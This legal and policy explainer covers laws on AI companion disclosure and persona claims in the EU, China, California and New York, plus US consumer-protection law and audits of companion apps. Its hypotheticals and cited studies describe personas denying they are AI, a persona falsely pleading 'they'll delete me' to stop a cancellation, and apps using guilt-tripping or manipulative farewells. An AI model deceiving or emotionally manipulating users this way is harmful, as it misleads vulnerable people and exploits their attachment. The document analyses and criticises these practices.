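Article 50(1) of the AI Act, already in force, requires a provider to design an interactive system so that people learn they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments that postponed the Act's rules on high-risk systems, did not change the substance of the transparency duties. The duty to inform people doesn't depend on the Commission's guidelines on transparency. According to the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication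 from the Commission* (2026), those guidelines become applicable only on formal adoption, once every language version is ready.

The European Commission reads the exception narrowly. A provider can rely on it only if an average member of the likely audience, which may be wider than the intended one, would have almost no doubt that the system is AI. General awareness that chatbots exist is not enough. If the public can use the system, and children or other vulnerable people among them would find it less obvious that it is AI, the exception does not apply.

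This makes the android a harder case in Europe than in California. Her speeches about waking up inside a machine strongly suggest that she is AI, but anyone can open the site, and a twelve-year-old might well wonder whether a person is typing her replies. Her developer would be unwise to rely on the exception when a one-sentence notice on the page would remove the risk. Ines, the ship's doctor in the browser game, has a better claim to the exception. The Commission's examples of obvious AI include characters in a single-player video game, where the player knows that no other human can take part, provided it is also obvious to all users that the character is AI.

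Under the guidelines, several common shortcuts are insufficient by themselves: a sentence in the terms and conditions, a vague word such as "assistant", a general statement that a website uses AI, and a technical remark that the system runs on a language model.

One prominent notice before the first interaction is normally enough. For AI companions, however, the Commission considers periodic reminders "likely to be necessary" because users may form emotional attachments, though it doesn't specify an interval. It also expects providers to make sure the system discloses that it is AI whenever a user asks or seems likely to be confused about it.

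Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act also requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output so that software can detect it as AI-generated. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* says that systems already on the market before August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Marking may be harder for a small developer than the notice, which anyone can write. Text is difficult to mark in a way that survives copying and editing, and a hobbyist would have to rely on someone else's tool. What a provider must do depends partly on the cost of marking and the state of the art.

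Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The Act caps fines for small and medium-sized companies at the lower of the two figures, so the maximum for the subscription app, with revenue of about $480,000 a year, would be roughly $14,400. Since its founders built on another organisation's model, a national market surveillance authority would normally handle the case. The EU's own AI Office has authority mainly where the same organisation provides both the model and the system.

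### China's notice and its user thresholds

China's Interim Measures on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026, as Duball reports in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*. They apply to services that offer the public in China continuing emotional interaction by imitating a person's character, thinking and way of communicating. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), the Measures don't mention foreign providers and are unlikely to apply to them. They therefore cover a hobbyist in Chengdu who offers such a service, but probably not one in Lisbon.

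Article 18 requires providers to take effective measures to show users that they are dealing with an AI service and not a natural person, according to the law firm City-Yuwa's full Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). If a user shows signs of excessive dependence or addiction, the provider must remind that user, with a pop-up or something equally prominent, that the content comes from AI. After every two hours of continuous use, the provider must also remind the user to keep an eye on the time.

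Latham & Watkins list the two-hour reminder among the measures for users who show signs of dependence. City-Yuwa's translation puts it in a separate sentence about continuous use in general, which suggests that every user should get it. In the final version, the reminder is about time, but an earlier draft combined it with the notice that the user is interacting with AI. Scientific American's *China's Plans for Humanlike AI Could Set the Tone* describes a proposal to tell people that they were using AI when they logged in and again every two hours.

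The user thresholds apply to safety assessments. A provider must assess its service and report to the provincial internet regulator when it reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. It must do the same when it launches a service or adds a related function, so small services are covered too. The report must cover, among other matters, training data, how the provider handles users in crisis, how many users it has, their ages and how long they spend on the service. For a developer in China with 50 users, this is a far heavier burden than displaying a notice.

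Where no other law sets a penalty, regulators will typically warn a provider that leaves out the notice and order it to correct the problem. If the provider refuses, or the circumstances are serious, they can order it to stop the service and fine it 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000). The fine is 100,000 to 200,000 yuan if the violation endangers life or health and results in harm.

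### A persona that contradicts its banner

Suppose the subscription app offers a persona named Daniel, whose character file instructs the model never to admit to being artificial. A banner at the top of every chat reads "Daniel is an AI character, not a human". When an adult subscriber asks Daniel whether he is real, he replies that of course he is, and that the company makes everyone display the banner.

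The founders have probably complied with California's notice rule. SB 243 requires the operator to give a clear and conspicuous notice, and for adults it doesn't regulate what the chatbot says about itself afterwards. The strip is plain, permanent and next to the conversation. The subscriber's best argument is that Daniel made the notice unclear by explaining why it was supposedly wrong, which gave her a reason to disbelieve it. If he had only said "I'm human", she could have taken that as part of the fiction that the strip describes. A court might take this argument seriously.

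The founders have probably complied in New York too, since the strip displays the statement that article 47 requires. It is unclear whether a permanent strip counts as a notice every three hours. Under a literal reading it does, because it is always on display, but people stop noticing things that never change. A short message in the chat would remove the doubt. In both states the lie may still break other rules, particularly if the subscriber is a child.

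The founders have a weaker case under Utah's law, because the subscriber asked a clear question and received a false answer. The 2025 amendments protect a company whose AI clearly discloses that it is AI at the start of the interaction and throughout it. The founders would point to the strip, but they could hardly claim that the disclosure lasted throughout when Daniel denied being AI halfway through.

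The Commission reads Article 50(1) as requiring the system to tell users it is AI when they ask, even if a banner elsewhere on the screen discloses this. On that reading, the founders have broken EU law. A court could be more lenient, because the Commission's guidelines are not binding and the banner did inform the user. But an instruction never to admit to being AI is hard to reconcile with a duty to design the system so that people are informed.

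China's rule probably leads to the same result, though Article 18 does not specifically address direct questions. A provider's measures must be effective, and a notice is not effective if the persona persuades users to disbelieve it.

The founders could solve the problem in all five places by deleting the instruction and having the app itself answer when a user appears to ask whether Daniel is real. The app would show a fixed message, not written in Daniel's voice, and then let the story continue.

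### What notices do to users

A notice can correct a user's false belief that they are talking to a person. It might also weaken the user's attachment to a persona or reduce the time they spend with it, but those effects need separate evidence.

The case for correcting false beliefs is strong. Someone who thinks Daniel is a carpenter should learn that he is an AI before she lends him money or plans a visit. The Commission defends Article 50(1) largely on this ground, arguing that people who know they are dealing with AI can make informed decisions, judge how far to trust it and avoid relying on it too much.

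It is much less clear that notices weaken attachment, because many people who become attached to a persona already know it is AI, as members of the forum r/MyBoyfriendIsAI do. In an opinion paper published in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in February 2026, the public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that mandatory reminders may be useless or even harmful for such users. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* explains their reasoning.

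The researchers begin with several studies in which people in relationships with chatbots formed strong attachments despite knowing that their companions were not human. They add that this knowledge may even deepen the attachment. People confide in a chatbot partly because it will not judge them or gossip about them, and confiding in someone tends to make people feel closer. A reminder could also hurt users who draw real comfort from a companion but are sad that it isn't human, by bringing that sadness back when they may feel they have nobody else. In the most extreme case, the researchers fear, a user might want to leave this reality to join the chatbot. They cite the final message of a young person who died by suicide, which expressed such a wish.

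Some of these steps are better supported than others. The studies of people in relationships with chatbots show that knowing a companion is AI doesn't always prevent attachment. They can't show that it never does, because anyone who lost interest on learning this would not have been in a relationship to study. The suggestion that reminders could contribute to suicide rests, in this account, on one message and a plausible mechanism. That is too little to justify abolishing notices, but it is a decent reason to be careful about when they appear.

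A defender of the laws can also reply that the argument is mainly against repeated reminders and gives little reason to object to a notice at the start, before any attachment exists. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo accept that reminders may be useful in some contexts. Children and confused users may also need to be told more than once. Letting users forget that a persona is AI can also harm them, especially if they discover the truth later.

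The reply is weaker for reminders required at set intervals. Someone who has been talking to a persona for three hours without a break is more likely than most users to be lonely or in distress, and New York's rule has no exception for a conversation about suicide. China's pop-up goes to users who show signs of dependence, the people the two researchers worry about most. California's rule for children, which applies from July 2027, does not set an interval, so an operator could delay a reminder until a painful conversation has moved on. That flexibility seems sensible, because no one can say with much confidence what the right interval is.

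A companion app could test this disagreement with a randomised trial. It could assign adult users to an opening notice alone or to an opening notice with regular reminders, then compare the two groups' attachment, loneliness, minutes of use and beliefs about the persona some weeks later. The app could run the trial in California, where SB 243 does not require repeated notices for adults, but not in New York, where omitting the reminders would be unlawful.

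### The cost of a notice, and what happens when the file moves

For a developer working alone, the basic notice is one of the easiest duties in companion law to meet. It takes an opening line, a permanent label and a timer, which someone able to build a chat page could probably add in an afternoon. One message can also help satisfy several laws. If a chat page displays a reminder every two hours that the user has been talking for two hours and that Daniel is AI and not a human, it meets New York's three-hour rule and China's reminder about time, and it should largely satisfy the Commission's expectation of periodic reminders.

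Recognising when a user wants to know the truth is harder. A filter that looks for "are you real" will miss a user who asks Daniel what his mother's name is and seems to mean it. The developer could have a second model check each message, but that would add to the hobbyist's $30 monthly bill. China requires detecting dependence, which means watching how individual people behave over time. The hobby website has no accounts, so it would have to collect far more about its visitors than it does now. Finding out what the rules are would also add to the bill, since an hour of a lawyer's time would probably cost more than several months of hosting.

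All of this work goes into the interface, so the notice isn't copied with the character. When someone opens Daniel's character file in another chat program, the strip, the timer and the fixed answer don't appear. Nobody has to remove them, because they were never part of the file.

The developer can put some disclosure in the character file. The greeting could begin by stating that Daniel is an AI character, and the instructions could tell the model to say so if anyone sincerely asks. Both would be copied along with the character, but the next person can delete them. Training an adapter to give the honest answer would make that answer somewhat harder to remove, though a downloader can use the text without the adapter. The European Commission encourages, but doesn't require, developers of open-source components and general-purpose models to build in measures that help identify AI interactions.

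The missing notice matters little when the only user is the downloader, who knows that Daniel is software. It matters much more if the downloader connects Daniel to a messaging account and lets him talk to strangers, who see only a name and a photograph. If anyone then has a duty to give notice, it is the downloader, who may never have seen the original strip and may have chosen the file because it came without one.

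## Rules on personas that claim to be sentient, human or in love

In California and New York, a persona with a clear notice that it is AI is probably still allowed to contradict that notice, at least with adults. But in 2026 both states passed child-protection laws that limit what a persona may say, even if the screen shows a clear notice.

Lawmakers have tried to restrict four claims by AI personas. A claim to be human is false, and the developer knows it. A claim to be conscious or have feelings is harder to judge, because there is no accepted test for consciousness in software. A declaration of love also implies feelings, and it invites the user into a relationship. A claim to hold a professional licence is always false and may lead someone to rely on bad medical advice.

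### How five companion products answered "are you human?"

In early November 2026, the legal scholar Andelka Phillips asked five companion products whether they were human and published their replies in *The Ticker Tape*. Only Pi said plainly that it was an AI. A character on Character.AI replied "Yes, I am", and the site's Oscar Wilde called himself "quite human". On Nastia, one companion claimed to be "fully flesh and blood", while another said it was not quite human but felt "very much alive in here".

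A Nomi companion said it thought it was human because it had thoughts and emotions. When Phillips then asked whether anyone on the platform was an AI, it couldn't say whether it was one. Kindroid's character claimed to be "mostly" human, saying it had been born human and had then lived longer than nature allows.

These examples can't show how often companions falsely claim to be human. Phillips offers them as an interlude before an essay on the industry, and the wording of the question varied. Two of the characters seem to have been playing time travellers, so a user who chose them might have taken the answer as part of the story. The replies do show why the exact wording of a ban matters. The Nastia companion that said it felt "very much alive" would break a ban on claiming to be alive but not one on claiming to be human.

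### California's list

From 1 July 2027, SB 1119 requires an operator that admits children to take "reasonable measures" to prevent its chatbot from doing any of 14 things with a child. One of these, in the approved text that GovBuddy reproduces, is claiming to be "sentient, conscious, capable of emotion, or human".

The words "capable of emotion" were a late addition to the bill. Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), an analysis of the June version, lists only "sentient, conscious, or human". The addition greatly widens the ban, because few personas say they are sentient but many say "I missed you". Read literally, the ban even covers "I'm happy to help", though a prosecutor would have little reason to bring a case over that phrase.

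Another item is "expressing or simulating romantic interest in the child". Because this includes "simulating", an operator can't defend itself by pointing out that software has no romantic interest to express.

California doesn't ban friendship with a chatbot, but several other items limit what that friendship can be like. The operator must try to stop the chatbot from claiming to understand the child through a special or unique relationship, encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support, and praising the child excessively. The chatbot also mustn't suggest that the child needs to come back often, or ask for gifts or purchases to maintain the relationship. A 15-year-old could still have an AI chess partner with a sense of humour, but the operator would have to try to stop it from telling her that nobody else understands her.

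The act doesn't define "reasonable measures". The founders of the subscription app could write the limits into each character file, train their adapter on examples in which the character doesn't claim feelings, and have a second model check replies to children. They could test the characters before release with questions such as "do you love me?" Since the act requires them only to take measures, one reply among thousands that breaks the limits would not automatically break the law.

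### New York's list

The New York State Senate's text of S9051B defines 12 categories of "unsafe AI companion features", which are design features that do certain things "at any point" while a user interacts with the AI. The first category covers any output in which the AI comes across as someone, whether real or invented, who is a human being, is alive or has human feelings. A separate category covers features that deceive minors about the AI's "mechanical and non-sentient nature". An output is deceptive if it tends to deceive minors, including "credulous and unthinking" ones, so it can be deceptive even if most teenagers would see through it.

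New York's relationship ban is much broader than California's. It covers any output stating or implying that the AI has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or is an authority figure. *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human* (Yanes, 2026) quotes Governor Hochul as saying that no company should offer children chatbots that pretend to be "their friend or more". The chess partner would therefore violate the ban by calling himself the girl's friend.

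Other categories cover flattery, personal opinions even when the user asks for them, and unprompted questions about the user's feelings. A chatbot also can't use health details or other personal matters it learned from the user more than 12 hours ago or in an earlier session. The attorney general can add other features that simulate companionship to the list.

*New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) relays two examples from the Future of Privacy Forum. In one, a chatbot tells a child "I'm proud of you for telling me that", which could be encouragement or unlawful flattery. In the other, a child mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a chocolate bar that contains peanuts. The memory rule may stop the chatbot from using the allergy information to warn the child, which looks like a drafting mistake. California's default limit on memory avoids this by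 making an exception for information necessary for the child's safety.

S9051B has no equivalent of "reasonable measures" either. Brinsa reports that the Future of Privacy Forum considers it uncertain whether a single unexpected output could make an operator liable. This matters because a language model will occasionally produce almost anything. Suppose the subscription app has 4,000 subscribers, none of whom has passed an age check, and sends each of them 50 replies a day. If one reply in 10,000 breaks a rule, the app sends 20 unlawful replies a day. The maximum penalty is $25,000 per violation, and the act doesn't specify whether a violation is a reply, a user or a feature.

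The act's text sets the start date at 1 January 2027, and Levy, Yanes and LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, all report the same date. Bot Mutiny found a news report that gave 1 June 2027 and couldn't reconcile it with the text. It also warned that the governor's approval memo, which it hadn't read, might change the date.

A memo can't change the date in the act by itself. New York governors sometimes sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will amend it the following year, and a memo may record that agreement. But the original date stands until the legislature passes an amendment, so developers should plan for 1 January.

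### Which users the bans protect

The list in California's SB 1119 applies to an operator's dealings with children. If an operator establishes its users' ages and keeps children out, SB 1119 doesn't restrict what its personas can claim.

New York instead bars an operator from providing the listed features to any user in the state unless the operator doesn't know the user to be a minor and has used a permitted method to determine that the user isn't one. An "adults only" clause in the terms of service doesn't lift the ban, because it applies to each user until the operator has checked that user's age.

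The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, a memo opposing an earlier version of the bill, argues that these conditions contradict each other because the definition of a covered minor depends on what the operator actually knows, yet the operator must check everybody. The objection still applies to the enacted text, but the two conditions can work together. If a 16-year-old gets through a proper check and later mentions being in tenth grade, the operator arguably then knows that the user is a minor and must withdraw the features.

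The two states' rules have nearly the same effect on a developer who doesn't check users' ages, because California's list then applies to every user too. The hobby website has no age check, so from January its android must stop claiming to be alive or to feel human emotion when talking to New Yorkers, unless the hobbyist adds one or blocks visitors from the state. California's list would also apply from July if the android counts as a companion chatbot there, which is doubtful as long as it doesn't remember visitors.

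California and New York differ more in how they treat the subscription app. If the app keeps children out and relies on the age signal that California's law points to, from the phone's operating system or the app store, Daniel can tell Californian subscribers that he loves them. Before he could say it in New York, the founders would have to make sure that the same signal also satisfies that state's rules. Until a New York subscriber passes a valid age check, Daniel has to present himself as a machine, and he can't express opinions or remember personal details such as her divorce.

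An industry association, CCIA (2026), asked New York to protect only children under 13, arguing that a 16-year-old doing research for school uses the internet very differently from a 7-year-old playing games. The point about age differences is fair, but this limit would exclude teenagers, who are the subject of most of the lawsuits that prompted these laws. Different rules for younger and older children would answer the objection better. California already has one such rule, which allows slightly more use of stored conversations from the age of 16.

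### Personas that claim a professional licence

Laws on professional claims protect adults as well as children. Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect* describes several that states passed in 2025. Illinois banned AI systems from communicating therapeutically with clients in therapy or psychotherapy settings, and Nevada and Utah regulate chatbots in mental health services. Nevada's act forbids providers from claiming that their AI can give professional mental health care.

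California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, prohibits words in an AI system's advertising or functions that imply a licensed person is providing health care or advice. The law applies to both developers and deployers of the system.

Suppose the subscription app adds Elin, whose character file describes her as a licensed psychologist with 15 years of practice. A 50-year-old man tells her about his panic attacks, and she advises him to stop taking his tablets. AB 489 almost certainly forbids presenting her this way in California, whatever the user's age. The banner that labels her an AI character may not protect the founders, because the law targets phrases like "licensed psychologist". Ines, the ship's doctor in the browser game, is much safer, because a player whose sailor has scurvy has no reason to think that a real physician is prescribing the treatment.

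The two new children's laws also cover professional roles, though neither specifically bans a claim to hold a licence. SB 1119 covers attempts to diagnose or treat a child's health problems, with an exception for regulated medical devices. S9051B bans any suggestion of a professional relationship, which would include one with a tutor or football coach.

Lawmakers have found it easier to protect adults from personas that falsely claim a professional licence than from personas that falsely claim to have feelings. States have long restricted professional titles, whether someone holds a licence is a clear fact, and relying on a fake one can cause obvious harm. None of these reasons applies to a persona's declaration of love, which many adults pay to hear.

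In the table below, the California column also applies to adults if the operator doesn't establish its users' ages.

| Claim | California SB 1119: children | New York S9051B: minors and users with no age check | Specific rules for adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Bans the claim | Bans it, even from a fictional character | Notice laws, which often permit the claim if the notice is clear |
| Conscious or feeling | Bans claims to be sentient, conscious or capable of emotion | Bans suggestions of life or human emotion, and deception about non-sentience | None in these two acts |
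| In love | Bans expressed or simulated romantic interest | Bans any stated or implied personal relationship | None in these two acts |
| Professionally licensed | Bans most attempts to diagnose or treat | Bans any stated or implied professional relationship | AB 489 in California, and laws in states such as Illinois and Nevada |

### Vampires, androids and a persona who is "truly awake"

Neither new act has a general exception for fiction. California keeps the narrow exclusion for video games that Ines would struggle to meet, and New York has no exclusion for games.

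Suppose the subscription app admits teenagers, and a vampire persona named Casimir greets a 15-year-old with "I have been alive for four hundred years, and no evening has pleased me more than this one". California's SB 1119 does not list claims to be alive, but being pleased suggests emotion. The founders' best argument is that the bill concerns claims that the *chatbot* is capable of emotion, whereas Casimir is the one who is pleased, and that any reader of novels knows the difference.

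That argument is good while the teenager is plainly playing along. It fails if she stops playing along and asks whether the persona really feels anything, and it swears that it does. It would be reasonable for the app to recognise that change and reply out of character.

New York's wording leaves the founders much less room, because it includes a "fictional individual or character". They might argue that a vampire is undead, and so neither human nor alive, but he would still be a very dull character, because he couldn't have human emotions, offer opinions, compliment the girl or be her friend. He couldn't be her enemy either, if enmity counts as a personal relationship.

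How the rules apply to an android story can depend on who is speaking. If a teenager asks a chatbot for a short story in which a robot becomes conscious, the narrator can describe the awakening in detail without suggesting that the chatbot itself is conscious, and neither act forbids that.

On the hobby website, however, visitors talk directly to the android. Its developer could perhaps avoid New York's ban on claims to human emotion by rewriting the character as a strange intelligence with no feelings a human would recognise. But the character would still tell credulous children that a machine is conscious, which the separate rule on non-sentience covers.

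A child can love a character in a book, but a persona in dialogue can also answer her, ask her to come back, and adapt to what she has just confessed. That is a sensible reason to treat dialogue more strictly than narration, although interactive fiction then loses some of its most familiar plots unless the operator checks ages.

The third case is Vera, who is advertised on her web page as "Not a character. Truly awake." Neither list covers the web page, since California's concerns what the chatbot does and New York's concerns what it generates. Consumer protection law on deceptive marketing covers the page instead. But the page weakens any defence of what Vera says in the chat. If she tells a child in California that she is conscious, her developer can hardly argue that this was only fiction, although the same sentence from Casimir might be lawful there.

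In New York, a clear disclosure is not a defence for any of these personas. The Business Council objected that a chatbot that announces "I am an AI" in every interaction could still incur liability, and argued that only actual deception should count. The objection has some force for Casimir, because a teenager who chose him from a menu of monsters is not much deceived. But disclosure doesn't reliably prevent attachment, so if the law is partly meant to stop children from becoming attached, a disclosure defence would defeat that purpose.

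### The free speech objection

The First Amendment to the US Constitution restricts government control of speech, and courts are especially suspicious of laws that depend on what the speaker says. A rule that permits "I am a program" and forbids "I am alive" is such a law. Tech:NYC, an industry group whose members include Google and Meta, says the New York act's vague language raises First Amendment concerns, according to Brinsa. Gioino (2026) reports in *New York just banned AI chatbots from pretending to be human* that the bill passed the state Assembly unanimously. Repeal therefore looks unlikely, and opponents would probably have to go to court.

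The best precedent for challenging these rules is *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which the US Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors. The Court held that video games are protected speech and that a state can't invent a new category of forbidden speech just because the audience is young. Under that reasoning, a state will have trouble justifying a law that stops minors from talking to fictional personas.

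Adults can object too, because the New York act withholds these features from any adult who won't take an age check. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites. That ruling helps New York defend age checks for sexually explicit personas, but it helps much less with Casimir, because it concerned material that states could already keep from minors.

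All of this assumes that a chatbot's output is speech. A federal judge in Florida declined to accept that in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself following months of conversations with its characters. The company asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing in part that the characters' words were speech its users had a right to receive.

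In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. She agreed that the company could rely on its users' free speech rights but was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the characters' output was speech. The company had compared its characters with films and video games but, in her view, had not explained why words that a language model strings together are expressive in the same way. She also allowed claims that the app was a defective product where they concerned its design rather than the ideas its characters expressed.

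The ruling gives defenders of the new laws limited support, because Conway decided only that the lawsuit could continue, and other courts don't have to follow her. Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and other families in January 2026, before an appeals court had considered the issue, and no appeals court appears to have decided it since. Bot Mutiny looked for a court decision on S9051B two days after the signing and found none.

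A hobbyist may also have a better argument than Character Technologies did, because the person who built the android wrote her history, her manner of speaking and her reasons for believing that she is awake. The model generates its sentences from that material, and the more of the character a person has written, the harder it is to argue that nobody is expressing anything. The character file is ordinary text, so a law that punished someone for publishing it would face a still stronger objection.

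Supporters reply that the laws regulate product design. The New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill* presents S9051B as a ban on unsafe features, which the act defines as design features. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes a letter from 42 state attorneys general that lists making AI seem human among the "dark patterns" that impair people's autonomy. On this view, a persona that acts hurt when a child tries to leave is more like a product designed to keep people using it than a work of fiction.

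The design argument is persuasive for some items and strained for others. New York's memory limit concerns how the software uses stored data, regardless of what the persona says. A ban on features that put engagement ahead of safety is also recognisably about design. But the only way to tell whether a product has the feature of "suggesting that it is alive" is to read its words, so a state that bans this feature is still restricting what the product says.

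A court could therefore strike down parts of each list and uphold others, and because both acts are severable, the remaining provisions would stay in force. California's version seems more likely to survive a challenge, because it requires only reasonable measures and the founders could still argue that fiction isn't a claim about the chatbot. New York's inclusion of fictional characters closes a loophole, but it may also be the part of the act most likely to be struck down.

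### Whether anyone can know that an AI is not sentient

Another objection is that nobody can yet prove whether a language model is sentient, because scientists and philosophers don't agree on a theory of consciousness that could provide a test. A legislature that forbids the claim seems to treat the question as settled. If an AI did turn out to be conscious, California would be requiring its operator to try to stop it from truthfully telling a child so.

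The objection is right about the uncertainty, and it applies more strongly to New York's act, which treats the AI's "non-sentient nature" as an established fact. California's act only restricts what the chatbot may claim, without taking a position on what it is.

Uncertainty about whether AI can be conscious gives little support to a particular persona's claim that it is. An android persona, for example, insists that she is awake because her character file tells the model to play her that way, and the opposite instruction would usually make her deny it. If the same model will make either statement on request, neither is good evidence of what, if anything, the model experiences. A regulator doesn't have to prove that the android is unconscious before objecting to a developer who tells children, without any basis, that she is conscious.

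The harder case is a chatbot that tries to answer honestly. If a 12-year-old asks whether it has feelings, it might reply that scientists don't know for certain and that its own word is not good evidence either way. This answer is more accurate than a flat yes or no. It should be lawful in California, because it makes no claim to sentience. In New York, a strict reader could argue that even this doubt might mislead a credulous child about the machine's "non-sentient nature". The attorney general can make rules under the act, and could use them to confirm that operators may allow such an answer.

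## Consumer protection law on deception and dark patterns

The bans on sentience claims in California and New York mostly protect children and users whose age nobody has checked. An adult who pays for a companion has to rely on consumer protection law, which is older and more general and bars businesses from misleading customers or treating them unfairly. It doesn't list what a persona may not say, so a regulator must show that a particular claim or design meets a general test, and most of these tests are written for commercial activity.

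### The two American tests

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. The FTC enforces it, and state attorneys general enforce similar state laws.

Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a claim, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning that it is likely to affect their choices or behavior regarding the product. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the developer meant to mislead anyone. If an advertisement targets a particular group, such as elderly people, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand it.

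A practice can be unfair even if every statement is true. It must cause or be likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Under the FTC's 1980 statement on unfairness, a small harm to many people can be substantial, but emotional impact alone ordinarily isn't enough. That is a serious obstacle in cases about AI companions, where the main injury is often emotional.

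### An advertisement saying "she really loves you"

Suppose the subscription app runs an advert with a photograph of a persona named Mara and the words "She really loves you. $10 a month." Viewers could take Mara to be a woman, software that feels love, or software that behaves lovingly.

The advert is deceptive if a reasonable viewer would think Mara is a real woman. A prominent "AI companion" label would prevent that misunderstanding. If viewers take the advert to mean only that Mara behaves lovingly, it is true.

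The claim that software feels love is harder to judge. The FTC generally ignores obvious exaggeration, known as puffery, and the founders would argue that nobody takes the slogan any more literally than "baked with love". But the word "really" sounds like a reply to a viewer who doubts the claim. The founders' position would be even weaker if they had aimed the advert at recently bereaved people.

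If the FTC treated the slogan as a factual claim, it wouldn't have to prove that Mara feels nothing. Advertisers need a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it, and the founders have none. The case against Vera's web page is stronger because its wording, "Not a character. Truly awake.", rules out the fictional reading.

Materiality should be the easiest part to prove, since the FTC presumes that express claims are material and the advert presents love as the reason to subscribe.

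The FTC has acted against small AI companies over their marketing. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) describes the cases against DoNotPay, which promoted a "robot lawyer" as comparable to a human professional, and Workado, which exaggerated the accuracy of its AI detector. But both companies had made testable claims, and an agency with limited staff may prefer such cases to a dispute over whether a persona's professions of love are deceptive.

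### A persona that begs a subscriber not to cancel

Suppose a subscriber tries to cancel in the settings, and the app sends her to a chat with Daniel, the carpenter persona. He writes, "Please don't. If you cancel, they'll delete me tonight." In fact, the founders keep every character and conversation for 90 days in case the customer comes back.

The statement about deletion is deceptive even if the subscriber knows that Daniel is AI, because it is false about how the service works and is meant to change her decision about paying. "I'd miss you" is a weaker basis for a case, because a reasonable adult who has used the app for months may take the implied feeling as part of the fiction.

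Unfairness is harder to establish. If 200 subscribers a month try to cancel and a quarter of them pay for one more month because of the plea, they lose $500 in total. They can also avoid the loss if there is a working cancel button below the message, though less easily if the button appears only after they have answered Daniel. The plea has little offsetting benefit, because a neutral notice could be just as effective at warning subscribers that they will lose their conversations.

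The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA) is narrower and fits better. It requires online sellers that renew charges automatically to disclose the terms, obtain informed consent and provide a simple way to stop the charges. Mufarrige (2026), in *Remarks for Venable Ad Law Symposium*, cited the act and the FTC's case against Amazon, which agreed in 2025 to pay $2.5 billion over how it enrolled Prime members and made it hard for them to cancel. In July 2025, an appeals court struck down an FTC rule with more detailed cancellation requirements before it took full effect, so the founders have to work out for themselves what "simple" means. The safest design is a cancel button that works immediately and doesn't involve Daniel.

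### What an audit of five apps found

Researchers have found versions of these practices in popular apps. Rauh and colleagues narrowed a list of more than 130 apps to those that focus on simulated relationships and let users customise a character, then chose the five with the most users: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi.

In November 2025 one researcher followed a script through each app and recorded the screen. The first round covered opening an account and creating a character, and the second covered the free features and all the settings. In the third, the researcher bought in-app currency, subscribed, tried the paid features and cancelled. The researcher also left each app alone for 4 hours and for 25 hours to see what notifications arrived. The whole team annotated the first round. In the later rounds, two people annotated each app independently and then compared their annotations.

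Of the team's 575 annotations, 87 recorded dark patterns in the information users received, most often because something was missing or unclear. Only seven involved obviously false statements, and another 18 involved misleading ones, such as claims that a character had "infinite" memory. These 25 come closest to meeting the American test for deception, though leaving out important information can also be deceptive.

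Another 100 annotations concerned the choices the apps offered. About half recorded options with unequal prominence, for example a large "subscribe" button next to a tiny "X". All five apps waited until the user tried to use some features before revealing that those features cost money. Paradot told the user it was creating memories of their conversations, then showed a sales pitch when the user tried to read those memories. The team put 89 further patterns in an open category, including a full-screen video advert every time the user opened a chat in HiWaifu.

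The audit also recorded 171 instances of human-like presentation, ranging from 18 in Linky to 58 in Paradot. Generated content accounted for 84 and the interface for 67, while the source of the other 20 was unclear. A developer can't blame an unpredictable model for interface features such as Replika's diary of what the character supposedly did while the user was away.

Before cancelling, the researcher told each character about the plan to unsubscribe and delete the app. Nomi's character begged the researcher to stay and said it would miss them deeply. Replika's asked why they wanted to cancel. HiWaifu's tried to make the researcher feel slightly guilty and then described itself walking away. Paradot's sent a portrait with a blank expression and no text.

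The counts don't measure severity, and an app with more screens gives annotators more to record. The walk-throughs covered only a new user's early experience, from an account set up as a man looking for a woman, and the replies about cancelling were single messages. The annotators defined a dark pattern broadly, as any interface that changes choices or information to benefit the designer at the user's expense, whatever the designer intended. Many of the patterns would therefore not break any law. The annotators disagreed on about 12% of the items in the open category, often over where ordinary marketing ends, and a court would face the same difficulty.

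### Manipulative goodbyes

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied the moment when a user says goodbye to a chatbot. They first checked whether people do this. In three sets of chat records, between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations contained a farewell, and longer conversations were more likely to include one.

The researchers then tested six apps with 200 conversations each. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, then the researchers sent a prewritten goodbye and recorded the reply. Two people sorted the replies into six tactics, such as suggesting that the user was leaving too soon, hinting at something the user would miss, or acting as if the user couldn't leave without permission.

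| App | Replies that used a manipulative tactic |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

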